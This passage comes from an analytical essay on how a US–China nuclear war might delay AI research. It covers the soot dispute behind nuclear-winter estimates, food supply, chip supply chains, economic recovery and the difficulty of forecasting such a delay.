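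The fires produce soot, black particles of carbon. In the lower atmosphere, rain and snow remove most particles within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 kilometres up at the poles and nearly 20 at the equator, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot that gets close to the stratosphere can climb the rest of the way because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Smoke from the Australian wildfires rose this way from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020.

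Once in the stratosphere, soot spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. Land cools within weeks and the oceans over several years. For 5 million tonnes of soot, the most studied case, climate models project a maximum global cooling of about 1.4°C, according to the National Academies. Northern farming regions would cool by 1.5 to 5°C in summer. The cooling would peak two to four years after the war and fade over about a decade. Crops would get less light, less rain and a shorter growing season, and damage to the ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet radiation.

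Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how much food the world would have after wars that put six different amounts of soot into the atmosphere. They ran a climate model for each amount, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated the calories available in each country in the second year after the war. They assumed that by then people had eaten all stored food and countries had stopped trading food.

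| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads on cities | Change in China's food | Change in US food | Change in US food if people eat half the animal feed | People without food worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | −14% | −11% | +71% | 0.3 billion |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | −47% | −46% | about 0 | 0.9 billion |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | −64% | −62% | −33% | 1.4 billion |
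| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | −78% | −76% | −60% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | −84% | −86% | −79% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | over −99% | −99% | −99% | 5.3 billion |

For the worldwide figures, Xia and colleagues assumed that every country gives half its animal feed to people and shares out its food to keep as many as possible alive. They did not account for deaths from the war itself, new crop varieties, greenhouses or unusual foods, all of which would reduce hunger, or for shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase it.

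### The dispute about soot

These results depend on the soot reaching the stratosphere, and Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that most of it would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke in a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier studies had assumed that such a war would put 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather would remove it. About 0.8 million tonnes initially entered the stratosphere. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and the significant effects on global temperature ended within five years.

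The two groups disagree less about the climate than their conclusions suggest. When Reisner and colleagues placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, their model produced about as much cooling as earlier ones had. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the groups differ over how much soot the fires would produce and what kind of fires they would be.

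Researchers at Rutgers University, where Xia works, objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a place more like a suburb than a dense city and had simulated only 40 minutes of the fire. They also objected to the use of dry air, because water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which can lift a plume by several kilometres. The Los Alamos team replied that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. It added that its soot figure was an upper bound, because it had assumed that all the burnt fuel became soot.

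The answer may differ from one city to the next. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) simulated the same war with a different pair of models. Weaker fires, whose smoke rose only two to four kilometres, had a negligible effect on the climate, while more intense fires had a larger one. Intensity depends largely on the fuel load, the weight of burnable material per square metre. In *Nuclear winter may bring a decade of destruction* (Derouin, 2019), Reisner called the actual fuel load "the big question" in the dispute.

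Evidence from real fires has not settled the disagreement. Smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, which is about the height at which the two groups' predictions diverge. The Australian wildfires confirmed that smoke can lift itself, but only about 2.5% of that smoke was black carbon, and most of it stayed below 22 kilometres. Smoke from a burning city might contain far more black carbon and so rise higher and last longer.

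The National Academies did not side with either group. Their committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any particular war. It concluded that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well, and that the largest uncertainties are in the fires and their emissions and in how people would react. Errors also build up from one step to the next. Even for the climate's response, models disagree about how long soot would stay in the atmosphere. Starting with the same 5 million tonnes, they estimate that the amount still there would fall to about a third in anywhere from two or three years to eight.

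Researchers should be able to collect some of the missing data in peacetime. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the combustible mass of buildings across the contiguous United States from 1975 to 2020. A similar map of Chinese cities would help at least as much, because many of them consist of concrete towers built in the past 30 years.

### How much soot a war between the United States and China might make

No published study appears to have simulated the climate after a US–China war. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates additional skin cancer deaths in the United States and China, but it uses older simulations of an India–Pakistan war and a US–Russia war.

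The National Academies outlined a US–China war for future modellers to use. It involves 400 warheads, assuming that China uses about half its arsenal and the United States responds with a similar number. In the scenario, 180 warheads explode in or next to urban areas: 20 of one megaton, 120 of 500 kilotons and 40 of 100 kilotons. The committee didn't estimate how much soot this would produce, but an estimate can be scaled up or down from studies of other wars.

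The simplest way is to assume that each warhead on a city makes as much soot as in the earlier study. But most of these warheads are larger than the ones in those studies, so another way is to scale by the area they would wreck, using the two-thirds power of yield again. Measured in 100-kiloton warheads, the 180 are equivalent to

20 × 10^(2/3) + 120 × 5^(2/3) + 40 ≈ 480

| Study used as the basis | Soot in the stratosphere, scaled by warheads | Soot in the stratosphere, scaled by area |
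|---|---|---|
| Reisner and colleagues, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 1.4 million tonnes | 14 million tonnes |
| Xia and colleagues, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 6 million tonnes | 16 million tonnes |
| Xia and colleagues, 500 warheads of 100 kilotons | 17 million tonnes | 45 million tonnes |

The highest soot estimate is more than 30 times the lowest. According to the National Academies, small amounts of soot cool the world by about 0.27°C per million tonnes, and large amounts have a weaker effect per tonne. The lowest estimate would cool the world by about 0.4°C, a little less than the eruption of Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. The highest would cool it by roughly 5°C, about the same as in the last ice age.

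This inference is very weak. A large fire can send its smoke much higher than a small one, so neither way of scaling has good physical support. In the National Academies' scenario, 150 of the 180 urban warheads explode at or near the ground, where they would generally ignite a smaller area than they would in the air. The areas ignited by warheads aimed at the same city would overlap. The committee warned that a real war could involve more than twice as many warheads, or fewer than half as many, and China's arsenal has grown since its report.

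The estimates are more useful for comparing wars of different sizes. A theatre exchange that burned few cities would probably have little effect on the world's climate. At the highest rate of soot production in Xia's scenarios, twenty 100-kiloton warheads on twenty cities would put about 3 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, enough for a cooling of 0.8°C. That could cause serious food shortages in poor countries. Only a general exchange is likely to produce the tens of millions of tonnes on which the gravest view depends, and even that might not if the Los Alamos results are right.

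### Who would still have food

Several of the estimates fall between 14 and 17 million tonnes of soot, close to Xia's 16-million-tonne scenario. In that scenario, the United States could feed itself if people ate half the grain that now goes to animals. China would lose about 41% of its food even if it did the same. France would have a third more food than before, and the United Kingdom about an eighth less.

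With 47 million tonnes of soot, France would still have 11% more food than before if people ate half the livestock feed, but the United Kingdom would lose 72%. This difference matters to the idea that leadership in AI would pass to Europe, because laboratories in Paris might have a functioning country around them when those in London did not. France would also have hungry neighbours, though.

The chip industry is vulnerable to a halt in food trade. Japan grows less than two-fifths of the calories its people eat, Taiwan grows about a third, and South Korea grows about a fifth of the grain it uses. They pay for imported food partly by exporting chips, memory and silicon wafers. After a general exchange, their usual suppliers might have no food to sell, and few people would be buying chips.

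Foods that need little sunlight or tolerate cold could help. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether they could provide a balanced diet after 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere. Researchers have suggested seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. According to the study, the outcome depends on how much of the world's industry, energy and trade survives. Bacterial protein needs steel tanks, pumps, electricity and chemical engineers, so a government that chose it would use some of the same resources that chipmaking requires.

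Some places would probably avoid famine. Xia and colleagues found that Australia would be far better off than most countries because it grows so much wheat. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand if all its trade stopped. Both countries are good candidates for survival, but neither has a factory that makes advanced chips.

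### Whether output would restart before stocks ran out

Even without a nuclear winter, the countries at war would have to restart production while living on what they had stored. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) that survivors of a large attack would at first use up goods faster than they could make them. Recovery could begin if production caught up with consumption before the stocks ran out; otherwise, each year would be poorer than the one before. The office said it could not predict which would happen.

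Sidney Winter, an economist at RAND, had studied the same problem in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963). A simplified version shows what matters. Suppose that survivors have stocks worth S months of essential consumption, that production falls to a share p of what they need, and that it then rises steadily until it meets the need after T months. The total shortfall is (1 − p)T/2 months of consumption, so the stocks last only if

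T ≤ 2S / (1 − p)

The world's grain stocks equal roughly four months of use. They would cover the shortfall for 16 months if harvests fell to half of what people needed, or for 40 months if harvests fell to 80%. Slaughtering livestock would make the stocks last a good deal longer, but in Xia's scenarios harvests stay low for more than five years. Stocks could therefore cover the shortfall in a mild nuclear winter or in the first year of a severe one.

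Cold War planners worried most about bottlenecks, where the loss of one product stops the production of many others. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that ten Soviet missiles aimed at American oil refineries would destroy 64% of the country's refining capacity and kill about 5 million people. Without diesel, farmers cannot harvest and lorries cannot deliver, even if the fields and roads are intact. *Nuclear Crash* (1987), a study at MIT, simulated similar small attacks and found that they could do economic damage far out of proportion to the number of warheads.

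Other studies gave more reason for hope. Jack Hirshleifer reviewed earlier catastrophes for RAND in *Disaster and Recovery* (1963) and found that economies had often recovered surprisingly fast. He blamed some of the worst failures on policy, as in Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government seized grain and suppressed private trade. West Germany after 1945 is another example. Its shops stayed nearly empty while prices were controlled and people distrusted the currency, but goods reappeared within days of the currency reform in June 1948.

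But in those cases much of the outside world was intact, and farmers still had food, even if they hid it rather than sold it. In an essay subtitled *Why Do Recovery Models Recover So Fast?* (1986), Michael Kennedy and Kevin Lewis argued that the formal models showed fast recovery because they assumed survivors would manage what was left efficiently. To get a surviving generator to a refinery that needs it, a real official has to know that both exist, find fuel for a lorry and persuade the generator's owner, but a model can leave out these steps.

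The chip industry has many more bottlenecks than the economy of 1979. Chipmakers melt silicon in crucibles made from very pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines there in September 2024, but they began to reopen within about two weeks, and stocks further down the supply chain covered the gap. After a general exchange, the mines would probably be undamaged, but they might have no electricity, diesel or railway for years, and no crucible maker keeps enough quartz in stock to last that long.

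### Why chips are exposed even if most people survive

Advanced chips exist because a very large number of people can afford products that contain them, which spreads out the fixed costs. A leading fab costs $20 billion or more, and ASML spent about €4.3 billion on research and development in 2024. That is nearly €100 million for each EUV machine it sold, though some of the research was for other products. If the surviving world could afford only four machines a year, the same research spending would come to more than €1 billion per machine.

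ASML could cancel the research and build its existing model of lithography machine. Industry could then recover, but chips would be no better than those made before the war, so AI developers would have to rely on software improvements and larger numbers of chips.

Spending on research also falls faster than income, because people buy food, heating and medicine first. Suppose necessities take 40% of a country's income before the war. If its income halves and necessities cost the same as before, the amount left for everything else falls from 60% of prewar income to 10%, a drop of 83%. A food shortage would raise the price of necessities and could use up that remaining 10%.

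Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union is a partial precedent. Its economy shrank by about a fifth between 1990 and 1992, but research spending fell from 2% of national income to 0.7%, a cut of about 70% in real terms. By 2000, the number of people working in research and development had more than halved, even though no laboratories had been bombed. Many scientists went to work in shops or moved abroad, and Russia never regained its former position in electronics.

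The danger may be smaller than Russia's experience suggests, because Russia's government had lost interest in many of the projects it cut. A government that considered AI vital might protect it, as the Soviet Union protected its atomic bomb project when its people were hungry after 1945. But that project could do most of its work within one country. A government that wanted advanced chips would also need several trading partners in reasonable condition.

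Trade could fail even between countries that were not attacked. The National Academies note that supply chains, financial markets and communication networks depend on one another, so a shock could spread far beyond the people directly hit. Banks often finance shipments in dollars, and insurers might refuse to cover ships. Governments that fear hunger tend to ban food exports, and countries that run short as a result may withhold their own goods.

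### Could a collapsed society recover?

Few people who study catastrophic risks expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review that cites both Xia and Reisner, concludes that a nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) examined collapses of civilisation of increasing severity, including one in which 90% of people die and the climate changes sharply. She thought extinction within the following decades very unlikely, because the survivors would be numerous and spread out, and could live on stored goods while they learned to produce food.

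William MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and argues that people would probably rebuild an industrial society even after losing most of the world's population. Survivors would still have libraries, scrap metal, domesticated crops and broken machines to copy, and would know that electricity and vaccines are possible. He cites Hiroshima's recovery as one example, although the city had outside help.

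MacAskill's main worry is fuel. The first industrial revolution used coal that lay near the surface, and people have burned much of it. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks a second industrial revolution without cheap coal and oil would be possible but much harder. Survivors would have to rely on charcoal, water power and whatever solar panels still worked. This problem would arise only after a near-total collapse, because even a few surviving industrial countries would still have their deep mines and oil wells.

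Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of past societies, is less confident. In a 2019 essay for the BBC, he compared civilisation to a ladder whose rungs drop away as people climb. Ancient farmers could survive the fall of a state because they grew their own food. Losing supermarkets and water treatment would be far more dangerous for most people in rich countries today, who cannot feed themselves that way. But modern societies also have printed manuals, radios and AI models that could run on one surviving server, none of which earlier societies had.

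This debate bears only indirectly on AI research, because MacAskill is concerned with the very long-term future, in which a recovery that takes several centuries still counts as a success. For AI research, a delay that long would be the longest anyone has proposed. If an economy falls to a tenth of its former output and then grows by 2% a year, it needs 116 years to return to its old level. At 7%, roughly the pace of the fastest peacetime catch-ups, it needs 34. Civilization could therefore recover, as MacAskill expects, but take generations to do so, as the pessimists expect.

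| What recovers | What it needs | What could prevent it | Plausible time after a general exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Food, clean water, some public order | Severe nuclear winter with no trade in food | Decided within a few years |
| Basic industry | Fuel, power, transport, working money | Stocks running out before production restarts | Years where damage is light, decades in the countries hit |
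| The research frontier | A large market, trade among several rich countries, money left after necessities | Poverty or the loss of any essential supplier | A decade or more, possibly generations |

The times are rough judgements, since no study estimates them for this war.

### What each side would have to show

Pessimists who predict a halt lasting generations have to explain why no group of surviving countries could rebuild the chip industry. The United States and China together account for a little over two-fifths of world output. Without them, the world economy would be about as large as it was around 2005, when it supported a thriving chip industry, although fabs then cost a fraction of what they do now. Unless the surviving countries' economies also shrank a great deal, they would be rich enough to make fairly advanced chips.

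A severe nuclear winter is the most obvious thing that could shrink them that much. The pessimists would therefore need evidence that American and Chinese cities would burn in firestorms and put tens of millions of tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Without a severe winter, they would have to show that trade and finance would break down for decades in countries that still had enough food. The Great Depression and two world wars cut trade drastically, but it recovered within a decade or two each time.

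Even if the optimists showed that cities are hard to burn, they would not have made their case. Xia's scenario with 5 million tonnes of soot, which is near the low end of the range for this war, still leaves a quarter of a billion people without food. The optimists would also need reasons to think that food exporters would keep selling to Japan and South Korea, and that Europe could replace its American suppliers despite high unemployment and falling tax revenue. They would also have to explain who would pay to develop better chips when most of the former customers were dead or poor.

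The evidence on food supports the optimists for any nuclear war short of a general exchange. For a general exchange, it is strong enough to reject the claim that humanity would probably die out, but too weak to show whether the main surviving chipmaking countries would go hungry. A study of how fires would burn in Chinese and American cities could reduce that uncertainty considerably, and would cost very little compared with a chip factory.

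## How far such a delay can be forecast

Better data on city fires would remove only one unknown. A forecaster would still have to estimate how large the war would be, when it would happen, how it would affect each input to AI research, and when AI would have reached the milestone in peacetime. These estimates also affect one another. For example, the dispute about soot hardly matters if the war is limited to a theatre exchange.

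### Where the uncertainty comes from

The size of the war matters most, and forecasters disagree widely about it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a workshop at which nuclear experts, China specialists and skilled forecasters considered four hypothetical crises between the United States and China in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. The participants estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate, through steps such as a Chinese nuclear alert and nuclear use in the region, to a Chinese nuclear strike on an American state.

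Participants' highest and lowest estimates of the chance of such a strike in one crisis differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis recurred every second, a strike would be expected after about 11 seconds by the highest estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by the lowest.

The spread of estimates exaggerates the disagreement, because some participants who gave the smallest ones probably just meant "practically impossible". But participants also disagreed about how a war would escalate. On average, they gave a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow the route they considered most likely, yet between them they named at least five routes for every crisis. Experts in nuclear policy were no more or less worried than the others.

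The date of the war matters because the AI industry changes every year. By the early 2030s, for example, Arizona should have some advanced chip packaging capacity. In the compute-loss model, a halt in chip production also causes less delay when a milestone is close, because most of the chips needed to reach it are already in data centres.

For the response of each input there is at least some evidence, such as construction times and bombed cities. It is harder to know whether the inputs would fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recovery needs five inputs and each has a 20% chance of taking more than ten years. If their recoveries are independent, the chance that at least one takes that long is

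1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If a single cause, such as a collapse of trade, would delay either all five or none, the chance is only 20%. So two people could agree about every input and still disagree about whether a ten-year delay was likely.

### The path AI would have taken

Nobody could measure the delay directly, even after a war. People could record when AI reached a milestone, but they could only guess when it would have done so in peacetime, and current guesses differ by decades.

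In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project expected an "automated coder" in about 2027 or 2028. This is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simplest calculation uses three estimates by one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo. He thinks that AI already doubles the speed of coding at these companies, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mark the milestone. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

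5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

If AI now speeds up coding by only 4%, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives 44 months. One poorly measured number therefore changes the date by almost two years, as much as some estimates of the delay from a small war. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

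The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone. The institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The middle half of the forecast ran from 2039 to 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

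The gap is partly due to differences in the questions. Coding is a small share of all office work, and the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out wars and government bans. The panel's dates should in principle allow for both. The panel may also be too cautious. In April and May 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

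How much the peacetime path matters depends on growth after the war. Suppose a war destroys 90% of the world's chips and stops production for five years, and chip output then takes twice as long to double as it did before. If compute had been tripling every year and the milestone was two years away, the earlier formula for an outage gives a delay of about six years.

The calculation for a milestone due in 2050 needs a different growth rate, because tripling every year for 24 years would multiply the stock of chips about 280 billion times. Anyone who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore think that growth will slow a great deal or that something other than chips will determine when AGI arrives. If compute would have grown by 25% a year without a war, the same war delays the milestone by about 23 years. But if growth returns to its old rate after the outage, the delay is about five years in both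 cases, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive could still agree about the delay.

### Median and mean

People who agree on every probability can also report very different delays. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a two-year delay, a 30% chance of ten years and a 10% chance of 50 years. These numbers are invented. The median is two years, because more than half of the probability is on that outcome. The mean is

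0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.2 years

Someone could honestly call this a delay of about two years or of most of a decade. The next table shows the effect of shifting some of the probability.

| Chance of 2 years | Chance of 10 years | Chance of 50 years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 years | 9.2 years |
| 49% | 41% | 10% | 10 years | 10.1 years |
| 65% | 30% | 5% | 2 years | 6.8 years |

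The mean depends heavily on the longest delay, which is the least likely outcome and has the least evidence behind it. If that delay were 100 years instead of 50, the mean would rise to 14.2 years. Moving five percentage points of probability from the longest delay to the shortest cuts the mean by more than a quarter and doesn't change the median. Moving 11 points from the shortest delay to the middle one makes the median five times as long but adds less than a year to the mean.

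The mean also becomes infinite if there is any chance that AI never reaches the milestone. A government that wants to know how far a war could set back AI should still pay attention to the long delays that the median doesn't reflect. The best solution is to report several percentiles of the forecast, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, and a separate probability that AI never reaches the milestone.

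### How good long-range forecasts have been

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure the accuracy of old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast, for example, predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a machine that could only play chess would count. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000 is easy to check, and was about 10 parts per million too high.

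Most of the forecasts did not include probabilities, so even a correct one is weak evidence of the forecaster's good judgement. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran the best-known exercises never checked their results.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, provides better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups, of 13 and 34 people, to give probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about which countries would become declared nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, whose borders would change. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all the answers. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

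On nuclear proliferation, experts' forecasts had an average score of 0.034, better than the 0.057 of other well-informed people. The experts also beat a simple rule based on the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the two groups did about equally well, with experts averaging 0.097 and the others 0.092. Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, and it fell 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

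So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, and a nuclear war is the kind of shock that ruins forecasts even of slow-moving subjects.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Proliferation experts gave 11% on average and the others 18%. The experts scored better because nobody used one, but a single use would have reversed the ranking. One 25-year period without nuclear use is therefore weak evidence about which group understood the risk.

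For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, in which a forecaster who gave probability p to an event that happens gets a penalty of −ln(p). If a war happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 4.6, and one who gave it 10% gets 2.3. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, so the Brier score penalizes the more serious mistake only slightly more.

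Forecasts in this field can be far off, as American intelligence on China's nuclear arsenal shows. Kristensen and colleagues recount that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China had between 150 and 360 warheads and might have more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected that China would have more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s, less than half as many.

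Yet the 1999 figure was only a few years early. The Pentagon's count passed 400 in its 2022 report and 500 in its 2023 report. After decades of predicting growth that did not come, its analysts underestimated the growth that did. In 2020 they expected the stockpile to at least double over the next decade, but by their own count it doubled in about two years. Part of the jump may have been a correction to the earlier figure. They were counting physical objects that satellites can partly observe, and the effect of a war on AI research is much harder to estimate.

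### What forecasters say now

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk. It covered 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and half of them spent nine hours or more on their answers.

| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% |
| Fighting between China and the United States kills at least 500 by 2030 | 10% | 6% |
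| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Factor by which an invasion of Taiwan would raise that nuclear risk | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 12% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if China invades Taiwan, and the superforecasters' medians give 2%. Most experts also thought that, if a catastrophe happened, there was around a 10–15% chance that a conflict between the United States and China was the main cause. That implies a 0.5–0.75% chance of a catastrophe caused mainly by such a conflict by 2045. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a far higher figure, 7%, for a nuclear war that derails AGI, but their estimate covered all the great powers and had no minimum death toll.

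The experts disagreed widely about the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%. Few participants came from East Asia, and only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters estimated the effect of an invasion of Taiwan. The threshold of 10 million deaths also excludes most theatre exchanges. It would exclude a nuclear attack that killed 300,000 people in Taiwan, even if the attack stopped most of the world's advanced chip production.

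Betting markets have given higher odds of an invasion. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds from Manifold, where people bet play money, of 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These odds date from when the post appeared, and its author thought the first figure a bit high and had bet against it. They cover any invasion, and nearly all such invasions might be fought without nuclear weapons.

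None of these forecasts addresses how a nuclear war would change the date of advanced AI, and nobody appears to have asked a panel that question. The same post criticized AI forecasters for leaving out a war over Taiwan without saying so, and called for forecasts that assume one. The AI Futures Project has since explained what its forecast dates leave out, but it has not published dates for a world at war.

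In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would advance if it achieved certain hypothetical results. A similar panel could estimate how long a hypothetical war would delay progress.

### Why the obvious question gives the wrong answer

A nuclear war may be more likely in a world where AI is advancing quickly. So if a panel estimated the date of AGI with a war and without one, the difference between the two dates would not be the delay caused by the war.

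Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to be due in 2030 or in 2050. If it is due in 2030, rivalry over AI raises the chance of war to 20%. If it is due in 2050, the chance is 5%. In either case a war delays AGI by five years. Learning that a war will happen makes the fast path much more likely, with a probability of

(0.5 × 20%) / (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%) = 80%

The average date with a war is then

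0.8 × 2035 + 0.2 × 2055 = 2039

Without a war, the fast path has a probability of about 46%, and the average date for AGI is about 2041. The panel would correctly expect AGI two years earlier with a war than without one, even though every member believed that a war would delay it by five years.

Williams and colleagues similarly warn that a forecaster in their study might take an arms control treaty as a sign of better relations, and so of less danger, without believing that the treaty itself reduced the risk. Conditional questions are also easy to get wrong. Fifty of the 151 participants gave at least one answer that contradicted another of their answers or their written reasons. Some, for instance, put the risk of catastrophe below their overall estimate whether or not an event happened.

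One remedy is to have the panel forecast the same milestones twice. It first gives dates for a world without war. It then assumes that a war starts on a particular day for reasons unrelated to AI, and gives new dates. The difference between the two sets of dates is the panel's estimate of the delay, although nobody can check it against actual events.

### Questions that somebody could score

A question that can be scored needs a measurable outcome and an exact description of the war. "Nuclear use" is less clear than it sounds, because a test, a warning shot and an attack can look alike. The Carnegie Endowment avoided the problem by counting any nuclear explosion outside the attacker's own territory. That rule is easy to apply, but a question about AI should also state what the weapons hit. For a theatre exchange, it could read:

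> A nuclear weapon explodes on or above Taiwan before 2036, and none explodes over the American or Chinese mainland in the following year. How many months after the first explosion will companies outside Taiwan ship one million H100-equivalents of newly made AI chips in a single quarter?

Someone must also be able to check whether the forecast was right. Muehlhauser notes that agencies sometimes stop collecting the figures that a long-range forecast depends on, and many agencies would stop after a nuclear war. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question, which its panel decides by vote, could be resolved only if the panel survived. For a general exchange, a cruder test would be safer, such as whether any company is selling a newly made chip at least as fast as the best one from before the war. One person could check that by comparing the two chips.

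Most such questions would never resolve, because the war would not happen. One way to score forecasters anyway is reciprocal scoring, which gives them points for predicting what a group of skilled forecasters will say. Williams and colleagues used such scores alongside their main questions. The method rewards care and discourages wild answers, but forecasters who share a mistaken belief would still score well.

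Questions about parts of the problem that will resolve in peacetime would be more useful. For example, forecasters could estimate when TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona will reach volume production, how much high-bandwidth memory will be made by companies outside South Korea in 2029, or how many weeks the next fab to lose power will take to recover. Forecasters who do well on these questions would deserve more trust when they estimate how long a chip outage would last, and their answers would improve estimates of the delay even if no war came.

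Forecasting the full delay is most promising for a theatre exchange, because most of the AI industry would survive, there is evidence on how long its repairs would take, and somebody would be left to check the forecast. For a general exchange, a panel might usefully estimate the chance that anyone would make advanced AI chips within ten years. If the panel also forecast a date for AGI, the range would probably be so wide that its midpoint would mean very little.
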